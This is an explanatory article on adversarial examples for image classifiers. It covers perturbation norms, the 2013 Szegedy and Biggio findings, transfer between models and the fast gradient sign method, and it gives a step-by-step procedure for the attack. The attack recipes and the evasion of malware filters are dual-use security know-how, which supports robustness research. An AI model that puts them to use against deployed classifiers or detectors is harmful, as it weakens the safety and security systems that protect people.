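# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: why they matter for robustness, and how moving along the gradient produces them

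## Background: images as points, and the two kinds of direction

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "school bus". An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a classifier err. Usually it is an ordinary photograph that the classifier labels correctly, plus a change to the pixel values so slight that a person would call the two pictures the same. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a pattern that looks like television static, scaled down by a factor of 200, changes the label to "airliner" with 99% confidence.

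Real static of the same strength would almost certainly not have changed the label, and even much stronger static often doesn't. The pattern on the slide changes it because somebody computed the pattern from the classifier. Researchers study such inputs because attackers might use them, and because they measure a model's worst-case performance and give evidence about what the model has learned.

### An image as a point

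A digital image is a grid of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels with one brightness value per pixel, so 784 numbers describe an image completely. Colour images need three numbers per pixel. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 numbers. The files that Krizhevsky distributes list each image's 1,024 red values first, then its 1,024 green values, then its 1,024 blue values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of everyday photographs, has 150,528 numbers.

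Write those numbers in a fixed order and they become the coordinates of a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is 784, 3,072 or 150,528. An image with two pixels would fit on a sheet of graph paper, the first pixel's brightness running across and the second's running up. Nobody can draw 784 perpendicular axes, but the formulas for length and angle carry over unchanged. A perturbation is a list of d numbers that one adds to the pixel values. On the graph paper it is a move from one point to another, and like any move it has a length and a direction. (In a colour image each of the three values counts as a coordinate of its own, and the literature often says "pixel" for all of them.)

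A classifier is then a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that maps a point to one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, each class has one weight per pixel, and its score is the sum of pixel values times weights, plus a constant. A lecture in Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) gives the example of a four-pixel picture of a cat with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. With weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a constant of 1.1, the cat score is −96.8. The dog class has its own weights, which give a score of 437.9, so with these weights the classifier gets the picture wrong. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear operation between them, and also outputs one score per class.

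Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The loss is a number that is high when the correct class has a low probability. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the correct class gets 90%, 0.7 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on images held back from training.

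The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. For a linear classifier, it consists of flat pieces, which are parts of straight lines if the image has two pixels, planes if it has three, and hyperplanes if it has more. A perturbation changes the prediction when it moves the image across the boundary, so the fragility of a prediction depends on how far away the boundary is and in which direction.

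### One loss, two gradients

The loss depends on the image and the weights. A gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as either of them changes.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The images stay fixed, and each weight is repeatedly shifted a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe training as finding weights θ that minimise loss(θ, x, y), where x is an image and y its correct label, and an attack as holding θ fixed and finding a perturbation δ that maximises loss(θ, x + δ, y). The attack uses the input gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes, with the weights held fixed. If the entry for a pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02.

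The two gradients also differ in length. A linear classifier for MNIST has 7,850 adjustable numbers (784 weights and a constant for each of ten digits), so its weight gradient has 7,850 entries. Its input gradient has 784, one for each pixel, and so would the input gradient of a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, can compute both, so anyone who can train a model can also compute its input gradient.

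### How large is a change?

Comparing an adversarial perturbation with random noise requires a measure of size, and researchers mostly use two. The max norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, in an image of three pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) has a max norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The perturbation (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) has the same max norm but a larger L2 norm, about 0.069.

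The difference between the max norm and the L2 norm hardly matters with three pixels, but it does with many. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives a max norm of ε and an L2 norm of ε√d, which is 28ε for an MNIST digit and about 388ε for a 224 by 224 colour image. A change with a tiny max norm can therefore have a large L2 norm. To avoid this growth, some papers divide the L2 norm by √d, which gives a typical change per pixel value. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) report their perturbations this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

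The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that the experimenter allows, measured in a stated norm. For 8-bit images, the natural unit is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255 and cannot record anything finer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a sensible classifier should not change its prediction because of a difference that the camera or file format would discard. Experimenters often set budgets well above 1/255 and write them as multiples of it, such as 8/255. On MNIST, where each pixel is roughly either ink or no ink and people can read a digit despite heavy perturbation, Goodfellow and colleagues allow 0.25, or about 64 units.

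Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, thinks many people misunderstand the purpose of the perturbation budget. He says it lets the experimenter know the right answer without asking anybody, because an image close enough to a labelled 4 is still a 4. He therefore thinks the budget should be as large as possible without changing the true class. He prefers the max norm for the same reason. Excluding the 1s, he finds that the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart in L2. Uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel has a larger L2 norm, 4.8, even though it leaves a 4 a 4. In the max norm, the noise is smaller than the difference between the closest pair, at 0.3 compared with 0.76. This argument is about handwritten digits, and Goodfellow says the choice of norm depends on the application.

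### A classifier with two pixels

Suppose a linear classifier decides between "cat" and "dog" from two pixels, and suppose the cat score minus the dog score is

s = 3x₁ − 4x₂.

The classifier predicts "cat" where s is positive and "dog" where s is negative. The boundary is the line s = 0. The gradient of s, here (3, −4), has length 5. It is at right angles to the boundary and points in the direction in which s rises. Johnson (2019) draws this kind of picture in his lecture slides, showing the boundary as a line and the gradient as an arrow.

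Take the image (0.6, 0.4), for which s = 0.2, and move it by δ = (δ₁, δ₂). The score changes by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. That sum of products is the dot product of the gradient and the move, and geometry gives it a second form:

change in s = (length of gradient) × (length of move) × cos(angle between them).

Once the image and the length of the move are fixed, only the angle is left to decide the effect. Here are four moves, all with an L2 norm of 0.05:

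| Move | Angle to the gradient | Change in s | New s | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04) | 0° | +0.25 | 0.45 | cat |
| (0.04, 0.03) | 90° | 0 | 0.20 | cat |
| (−0.05, 0) | 127° | −0.15 | 0.05 | cat |
| (−0.03, 0.04) | 180° | −0.25 | −0.05 | dog |

The move at 90° runs parallel to the boundary, so it never changes the classifier's output, however long it is. The move at 180° takes the shortest path to the boundary and reaches it after a distance of only 0.2/5 = 0.04. If the correct class is "cat", the loss also rises fastest in this direction, so the input gradient points the same way.

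Under a max-norm constraint, no pixel may change by more than ε. The best move therefore changes both pixels by the full ε, lowering the first and raising the second, and the score falls by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The move depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries, but the drop in score also depends on their sizes. In 8-bit values the image is (153, 102), and changing each pixel by eight units, to (145, 110), is enough to make the prediction "dog".

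An adversarial direction is one along which a short move changes the prediction, and the usual way to find one is from the input gradient. A random direction is chosen without regard to the model. The standard method is to draw d numbers independently from a standard normal distribution and rescale the list to the desired length, which makes every direction equally likely. With a max-norm budget of ε, one can instead add or subtract ε at each pixel with equal probability, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in one of their control experiments. They point out that the expected dot product between such noise and any fixed list of numbers is zero, since the positive and negative terms cancel on average.

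In the two-pixel example, a random move of length 0.05 crosses the boundary if it points within about 37° of the shortest route, and roughly one direction in five does. But with 784 pixels and the same proportions, a random direction would in practice never be that close to the shortest route.

A real network is not linear, so the dot product is only an approximation, good for short moves. There is some reason to expect the approximation to hold up, because networks built with the most popular nonlinear operation, the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), are made of linear pieces, as Mądry and colleagues note. Only experiments can show how far one can move before the pieces change enough to spoil the approximation.

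### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for a test image with an "imperceptible non-random perturbation" that changes the network's prediction. They look for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that moves the image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so later work commonly sets a size limit and tests whether any perturbation within it causes an error. Recent papers still use the term in this narrow sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of inputs that look identical to the human eye but get different outputs, and *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scanning, starts from a minimal perturbation of a clean image.

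Goodfellow, who says he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, now favours a wider definition, which he and his co-authors first gave in an OpenAI blog post. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. It need not be a slightly changed version of another input. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, an unusual setting he had sought out, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The attempt also need not succeed, because if it had to, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and there would be no reason to measure it.

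He also separates the idea from human perception. A mistake is a departure from the correct answer, and people can be wrong too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) depends on this distinction because it studies adversarial examples for people. If adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, none could exist for people, because changing what someone takes a picture to be also changes what they perceive.

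Goodfellow concedes that the field has no agreed definition of an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses the wide sense, because what matters there is that an adversary supplied the input. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) deliberately returns to the original, narrow sense. The narrow sense is the useful one for comparing directions in pixel space because it includes a starting image, a length and a known right answer. The apple in its bag has no starting image, so it gives no direction to compare with a random one.

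### What the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it output a particular one. In Goodfellow's example of a targeted attack, someone trying to get into a building guarded by face recognition must be mistaken for a person who is allowed in.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the input gradient directly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can observe only the model's outputs. Other authors use the term for attacks with more or less access, and Goodfellow asks researchers to state what access they assume.

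An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights can't compute its gradient directly. If the model reports probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, measuring how the probability of the correct class changes, and repeating this for every other value. This crude method takes 150,528 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image, plus one for the unchanged image. The attacker can also use transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. *Adversarial Examples* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), a set of lecture slides, describes a procedure in which the attacker trains a substitute that mimics the target, computes the perturbation on the substitute, where every weight is known, and submits the result to the target.

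## 2012 to 2013: accurate classifiers are found to fail on nearly identical images

Researchers arguing for deep networks in the early 2010s assumed that a network that had learned to classify a training image would also correctly classify images very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues call this local generalisation. As they define it, for each training image x there should be some small radius ε such that the network gives the correct class a high probability at every point x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. The assumption seemed safe because a tiny change to a photograph doesn't normally change what it shows.

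High test accuracy made it seem even safer to assume that changes too small to see would not affect a classifier's answer. A test photograph of a dog is usually far, in pixel space, from every dog in the training set, because the dog, angle and light are different. Some researchers had argued that the many nonlinear layers of a deep network let it give the same label to images that far apart, such as views of one object from different angles. A network that could do that would seem unlikely to fail on a nearly identical copy of a familiar image. But the test images were only photographs that people had collected, and nobody had searched the space around them for errors.

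### Evading spam filters and malware detectors

Computer security researchers had been searching for classifier errors for years. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces these attacks back to 2004, when researchers showed that a spammer could get past a linear filter by changing a few words, starting with those that had the largest weights. By 2013 there was some hope that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Šrndić and Laskov reported that year that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM puts its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples, and a nonlinear one can have a curved boundary. They suspected that the protection came from a transformation that is hard to invert.

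Biggio and Roli now call that hypothesis wrong, because the attack suited linear classifiers and nobody had aimed one at the nonlinear classifier itself. An attacker doesn't need to invert anything, since the gradient of the classifier's score already gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack on this idea. (The paper dates from 2013 and the online copy from 2017. Šrndić and Laskov are among its authors.) Let g(x) be a score that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

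minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a measure of distance and d_max is the budget. The attack doesn't stop at the boundary, because a defender could catch an input that had only just crossed it by shifting the threshold a little. Instead it pushes g as low as the budget allows. Each iteration takes a short step against the gradient, and if the step leaves the permitted region, the algorithm moves the point back to the region's edge.

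In their first demonstration, they trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images to separate 3s from 7s. They limited the attack to a total change equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white. The attack turned a 3 into an image that the SVM classified as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented as counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until it reached that keyword's limit.

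The SVM with a curved boundary resisted the attack better, and small neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that favored files similar to known harmless ones. This gave the descent a direction to follow, and the networks then missed far more of the malicious files. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

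These experiments showed that moving along the gradient could defeat nonlinear classifiers. They provided less evidence about nearly identical images, because adding ten keywords to a PDF file has no visual equivalent and the only image classifier tested was linear.

### The smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class

Szegedy and colleagues published their paper in December 2013. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a different class. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the change they found was almost invisible.

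In symbols, with an image x of m pixel values, a classifier f, a chosen wrong class l and a perturbation r, their problem is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward, because a predicted class jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

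The loss here treats l as the correct class, so it is low when the network is confident in that wrong answer. They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the function curves and chooses its steps accordingly. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalized. In the two-pixel cat-and-dog classifier, the image (0.6, 0.4) lies 0.04 from the boundary. With c = 1, the solution lies 0.32 from the image, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 80%. With c = 2, the distance is 0.12 and the probability is 60%. As c rises towards 2.5, the distance shrinks to 0.04. At c = 2.6, the penalty is too large for the solution to reach the boundary, so it stops after 0.024 and the classifier still labels the image a cat.

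The best c is therefore the largest one that still produces the wrong class, and finding it means solving the problem many times. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.) In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) restate the procedure as a search for the c that gives the closest adversarial example, which can be done by repeatedly halving an interval.

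The penalty method would find the closest adversarial example if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the search may have missed a closer example. The distances that follow are therefore upper limits on the distance to the closest one.

### Adversarial distortion and random noise

The search succeeded for every image and network Szegedy and colleagues tried. One network was AlexNet, a large convolutional network for classifying everyday photographs, published by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in 2012. Across 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. In their randomly chosen printed examples, AlexNet labels every altered picture "ostrich". They also made a car detector miss cars. The detector was built on a network with about a billion adjustable numbers that had learned from some 10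 million YouTube images.

The detailed measurements are on MNIST. Three of the six models are linear classifiers with increasing weight decay, a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. Two are networks with two hidden layers, and the last is a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. Distortion is the typical change in a pixel's value, so it can be compared directly with the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed number to each pixel. All error rates in the table are for training images.

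| Model | Error on unchanged images | Average adversarial distortion (100% error) | Error with noise of 0.1 | Error with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium decay | 10% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, strong decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
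| Autoencoder | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Random noise of 0.1 hardly changes the error rate. The network with layers of 100 units misclassifies every image under an adversarial distortion of 0.058, but only one in twenty under noise five times as large. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits with noise of standard deviation 1. These are barely readable, yet accuracy on them is still 51%, compared with 0% on digits with an adversarial distortion of about 0.06.

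The important result is how short the distance is, rather than the 0% accuracy. The search continues until the prediction changes, so any classifier would reach 0% at some distance, even a perfect one once the 3 had really become a 7. Strong weight decay more than doubles the distance, from 0.062 to 0.14, but the classifier trained with it gets 20% of ordinary test digits wrong.

### The same images fool other networks

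Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the exact perturbation depended on chance details of a particular training run, which they thought natural to expect. They gave each model the images made for the other five. Images made for the network with layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3% in the network with layers of 100, and the reverse test gave 6.6%. Noise of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in either network.

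The strongly decayed linear classifier misclassified 21% to 25% of the images made for four of the five other models, but it also misclassifies 21.2% of the unchanged images, so the changes added little error. Images made for that classifier fooled the other models 34% to 76% of the time, but they were distorted about twice as much as most of the rest.

In a second experiment, the researchers split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered test digits by the minimum distortion needed to fool a network trained on the first half, about 0.06. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of these digits. A network with the same architecture as the first, but trained on the other half, misclassified only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of digits with noise of the same size.

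But when they kept the directions and lengthened the perturbations to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while error rates under noise of the same size stayed below 3%. This makes sense if the networks' boundaries lie in similar directions from an image but at slightly different distances, because the smallest perturbation that crosses one network's boundary may fall short of another's. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a year later that the directions agree because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Two networks can share adversarial examples even when they have no training images in common, so it is hard to attribute these examples to the peculiarities of one training set.

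### Rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues did not claim to know the cause. They calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights could amplify a small change in its input, and these ranged from 2.75 to 11. The product of the bounds is about 790,000, so the whole network could amplify a change by at most that factor. They point out that large bounds do not prove that the network is unstable, although small ones would have ruled out adversarial examples.

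They also conjectured how a network could generalise well and still fail on images so close to its test images. Adversarial examples may occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so that a test set almost never contains one, but these pockets may also be dense, so that one lies near virtually every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

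In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) illustrate the comparison with rational numbers by describing a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones. It is correct for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. It would score 100% on a random test set, even though it misclassifies numbers arbitrarily close to every test number. They then ask why a deep network would learn something so strange and how training would create these pockets of error, which Szegedy and colleagues had not explained in detail.

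The conjecture accounts for the two main observations, that random noise is mostly harmless and that a search nearly always succeeds. It also predicts that, if the pockets are tiny, a slight further change to an adversarial example should usually restore the correct answer, and a longer step in the same direction should leave the pocket. The transfer experiment incidentally tested this. When Szegedy and colleagues lengthened the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the networks for which the perturbations were made still misclassified every image.

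The linear classifiers are also hard to reconcile with the idea of scattered pockets. Their boundaries are made of flat pieces, which leave no room for such pockets, yet the classifier with weak weight decay is fooled by about the same amount of distortion as the deeper networks. The comparison with rational numbers can't be literally true of a network whose scores vary continuously with the pixels, because if a wrong class has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around it. Any pockets would therefore need some width, and measurements of the distance to the boundary in 2015 and 2016 gave further reason to doubt them.

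### What test accuracy had left out

The measurements did not depend on the conjecture, and they showed that a classifier with a high test score could still fail on images nearly identical to ones it got right. Test accuracy is an average over inputs drawn in the same way as the training images, so it reveals almost nothing about the worst point in the neighbourhood of an image, which is what the local assumption concerned. The network with layers of 100 units classified 98.4% of the MNIST test digits correctly, yet on average a perturbation of 0.058 was enough to make it misclassify a training digit it had classified correctly. A larger test set would have measured the accuracy more precisely without revealing these errors. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but are exposed as fake on inputs unlikely to occur naturally.

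The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. with independently discovering the gradient-based method in 2013, and still describes defence against it as an open challenge. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) gave Szegedy et al. the runner-up prize in its first Test of Time award for helping to start research on such attacks and defences.

But the two groups had asked different questions, which Biggio and Roli think later researchers often confused. The smallest perturbation that changes a prediction measures how sensitive a classifier is. Someone assessing security should assume that the attacker will use the largest perturbation allowed to get a confident wrong answer, and plot accuracy as that limit increases. Biggio and Roli warn that the classifier with higher accuracy on unchanged inputs can become the less accurate one as the limit increases.

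## 2014: one gradient step is enough

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow because it computed many gradients for every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one gradient is usually enough. Their method moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. They saw its success as evidence that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Many researchers had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

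### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Let J(x) be the loss on an image x with its correct label, with the weights held fixed, and let g be the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately linear:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_dη_d.

J(x) doesn't depend on η, so the attacker only has to make the rest of the sum as large as possible. A max-norm budget limits each ηᵢ to between −ε and ε, and changing one pixel uses up none of the allowance for the others. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which gives

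η = ε sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each positive entry of the gradient with 1, each negative entry with −1 and leaves any zero as it is. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the approximation is good, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient.

In the two-pixel classifier with score 3x₁ − 4x₂, the image (0.6, 0.4) has a loss of 0.598 if the correct class is "cat". Its input gradient is (−1.35, 1.80), so FGSM lowers the first pixel and raises the second. With ε = 8/255, the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.099. It actually rises by 0.105, and the prediction changes to "dog".

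The error in this example comes from the curvature of the loss, because the score is exactly linear. Halving the budget cuts the error to about a quarter, from 0.0060 to 0.0015. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives the general rule that the loss after a sign step differs from the highest loss within the budget by an amount of order ε². For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step raises the loss as much as any step within the budget can, because it lowers the score the most and the loss always rises as the score falls.

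### Other norms and chosen classes

With an L2 budget, the pixels share a single allowance, and it pays to spend more of it where the gradient is large. The sum of the terms gᵢηᵢ is the dot product of g and η. For a step of fixed length it is largest when η points along g, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to the permitted length:

η = ε g / ‖g‖₂.

The predicted rise in the loss is now ε‖g‖₂. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.05, the step is (−0.03, 0.04), which follows the shortest route to the boundary.

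Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derive both steps from one formula. For a budget in the Lp norm (the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p), the best change to pixel i is

ηᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

When p = 2, the formula gives the normalised gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the sizes of the gradient's entries matter less and the formula approaches FGSM. As p approaches 1, where the budget limits the sum of absolute changes, the budget concentrates on the pixel with the largest gradient.

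FGSM as derived so far is untargeted. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that this can produce dull mistakes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. To aim at a chosen class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label and takes a step that lowers it:

η = −ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)),

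where ∇ₓ denotes the input gradient. The minus sign makes this loss fall, which raises the probability of t. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that, with 1,000 classes, most targeted images made with a single gradient step failed to produce the chosen label, even on the network that supplied the gradient and no matter how large the step. The paper's explanation is that a single gradient lets the attacker search along only one line, and most classes may not have the highest score anywhere on that line.

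### The procedure

An untargeted FGSM attack with full access to the model goes as follows:

1. Choose a budget ε in the units of the model's input, for example 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Use backpropagation to compute the input gradient.
4. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign and multiply by ε.
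5. Add the result to the image.
6. Clip the new image, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
7. Run the clipped image through the network and check the prediction.

The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues published doesn't include step 6, clipping, but without it the result may not be a valid image. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely shared implementation in which clipping is optional. Clipping can weaken the attack because it cancels some of the changes. For example, a black background pixel in an MNIST image already has the value 0, so clipping undoes any step that would make it darker.

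Step 7 is necessary because the method does not guarantee that the classifier will make an error. It always changes the image by the full amount allowed, even when a smaller change would be enough, and it never checks whether the linear approximation held. But it is fast because it needs only one call to backpropagation, and this speed made it practical to train on adversarial examples. Lyu and colleagues estimate that computing such a perturbation for every training image roughly doubles training time.

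### An example with 10,000 inputs

The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* shows the effect with ten inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Adding 0.5 to the inputs with weight 1 and subtracting 0.5 from the others raises the score from −3 to 2 and the probability of the class from 5% to 88%. A change of 0.5 is noticeable here because the inputs are only between 1 and 5 in size. An image has many more inputs, so each change can be much smaller for the same effect.

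Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. A positive score means the correct class, and one image scores 1.5. Each input may change by at most 1/255, which is one 8-bit unit.

The sign step lowers every input with a positive weight by 1/255 and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.05/255, or about 0.0002. The 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.96, from 1.5 to −0.46, so the classifier predicts the wrong class.

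If a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract 1/255 at each input, each change still moves the score by 0.0002, but about half the changes raise it and half lower it, so the total change averages zero. The standard deviation of a sum of n independent terms of equal size grows only with √n, so here it is 100 × 0.0002, or about 0.02. The score has to fall by 1.5, about 76 times that standard deviation.

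If a coin toss decides the sign of each of the 10,000 changes, an average of 5,000 will lower the score, with a standard deviation of 50. Changing the prediction requires at least 8,825. The probability of reaching that number is less than 1 in 10¹²⁷⁰, so no feasible number of random attempts would find such a pattern. An attacker who reads the signs from the gradient could get up to 1,175 of them wrong and still succeed.

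The random perturbation and the sign step have the same max norm and L2 norm, and differ only in their signs. With random signs, each input would have to change by 0.3, or 76 units instead of one, for the effect to reach 1.5 at one standard deviation. Even then, the noise would change the prediction only about one time in six, ignoring clipping.

### The linear explanation

For n weights of average size m, the sign step changes the score by εmn. Coin-toss noise changes it by about εm√n if the weights are similar in size. With m = 0.05 and ε = 1/255, as in the example, the effects grow as follows:

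| Number of inputs | Change from the sign step | Standard deviation with random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 150,528 | 29.5 | 0.076 | 388 |

The core of the linear explanation is that adding inputs gives the attacker more small effects to line up without increasing the max norm of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography (hiding messages in images). A linear model responds to the pattern that matches its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

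The explanation accounts for adversarial examples in ordinary linear classifiers, which had been hard to explain with theories about deep networks. It also doesn't require pockets or strange curvature.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected one part of the argument. The formula εmn implies that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, but only if the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. In practice, networks usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the sums from growing with n. The effect of the sign step then grows with √n instead of n, while the effect of random noise stays constant, so the ratio between them is still √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for most common architectures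 before training, and found in experiments that it persists afterwards, though less so with stronger regularisation.

Deep networks aren't linear functions, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are linear enough for a linear attack to work, because designers choose nearly linear functions to make training easier. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, and so do maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Engineers tune even networks built from the S-shaped sigmoid function to operate mostly near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight.

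In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a version of this conjecture for untrained two-layer networks with one output, whose sign is the prediction. They scale the input so that its L2 norm is √d. With high probability, the size of the output and the length of the gradient are then both roughly 1. They also show that the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear in a large region around any given input. A step of constant length along the gradient, about 1/√d of the input's length, is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. The proof does not cover networks whose width is exponential in d, and the result might not hold after training, so the evidence for trained classifiers has to come from experiments.

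### What the first attacks achieved

The best-known image in the field comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of 2014, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then took one sign step with ε = 0.007, which, after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixel values, corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of signs alone "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence, so the step did not work by adding a faint picture of a gibbon.

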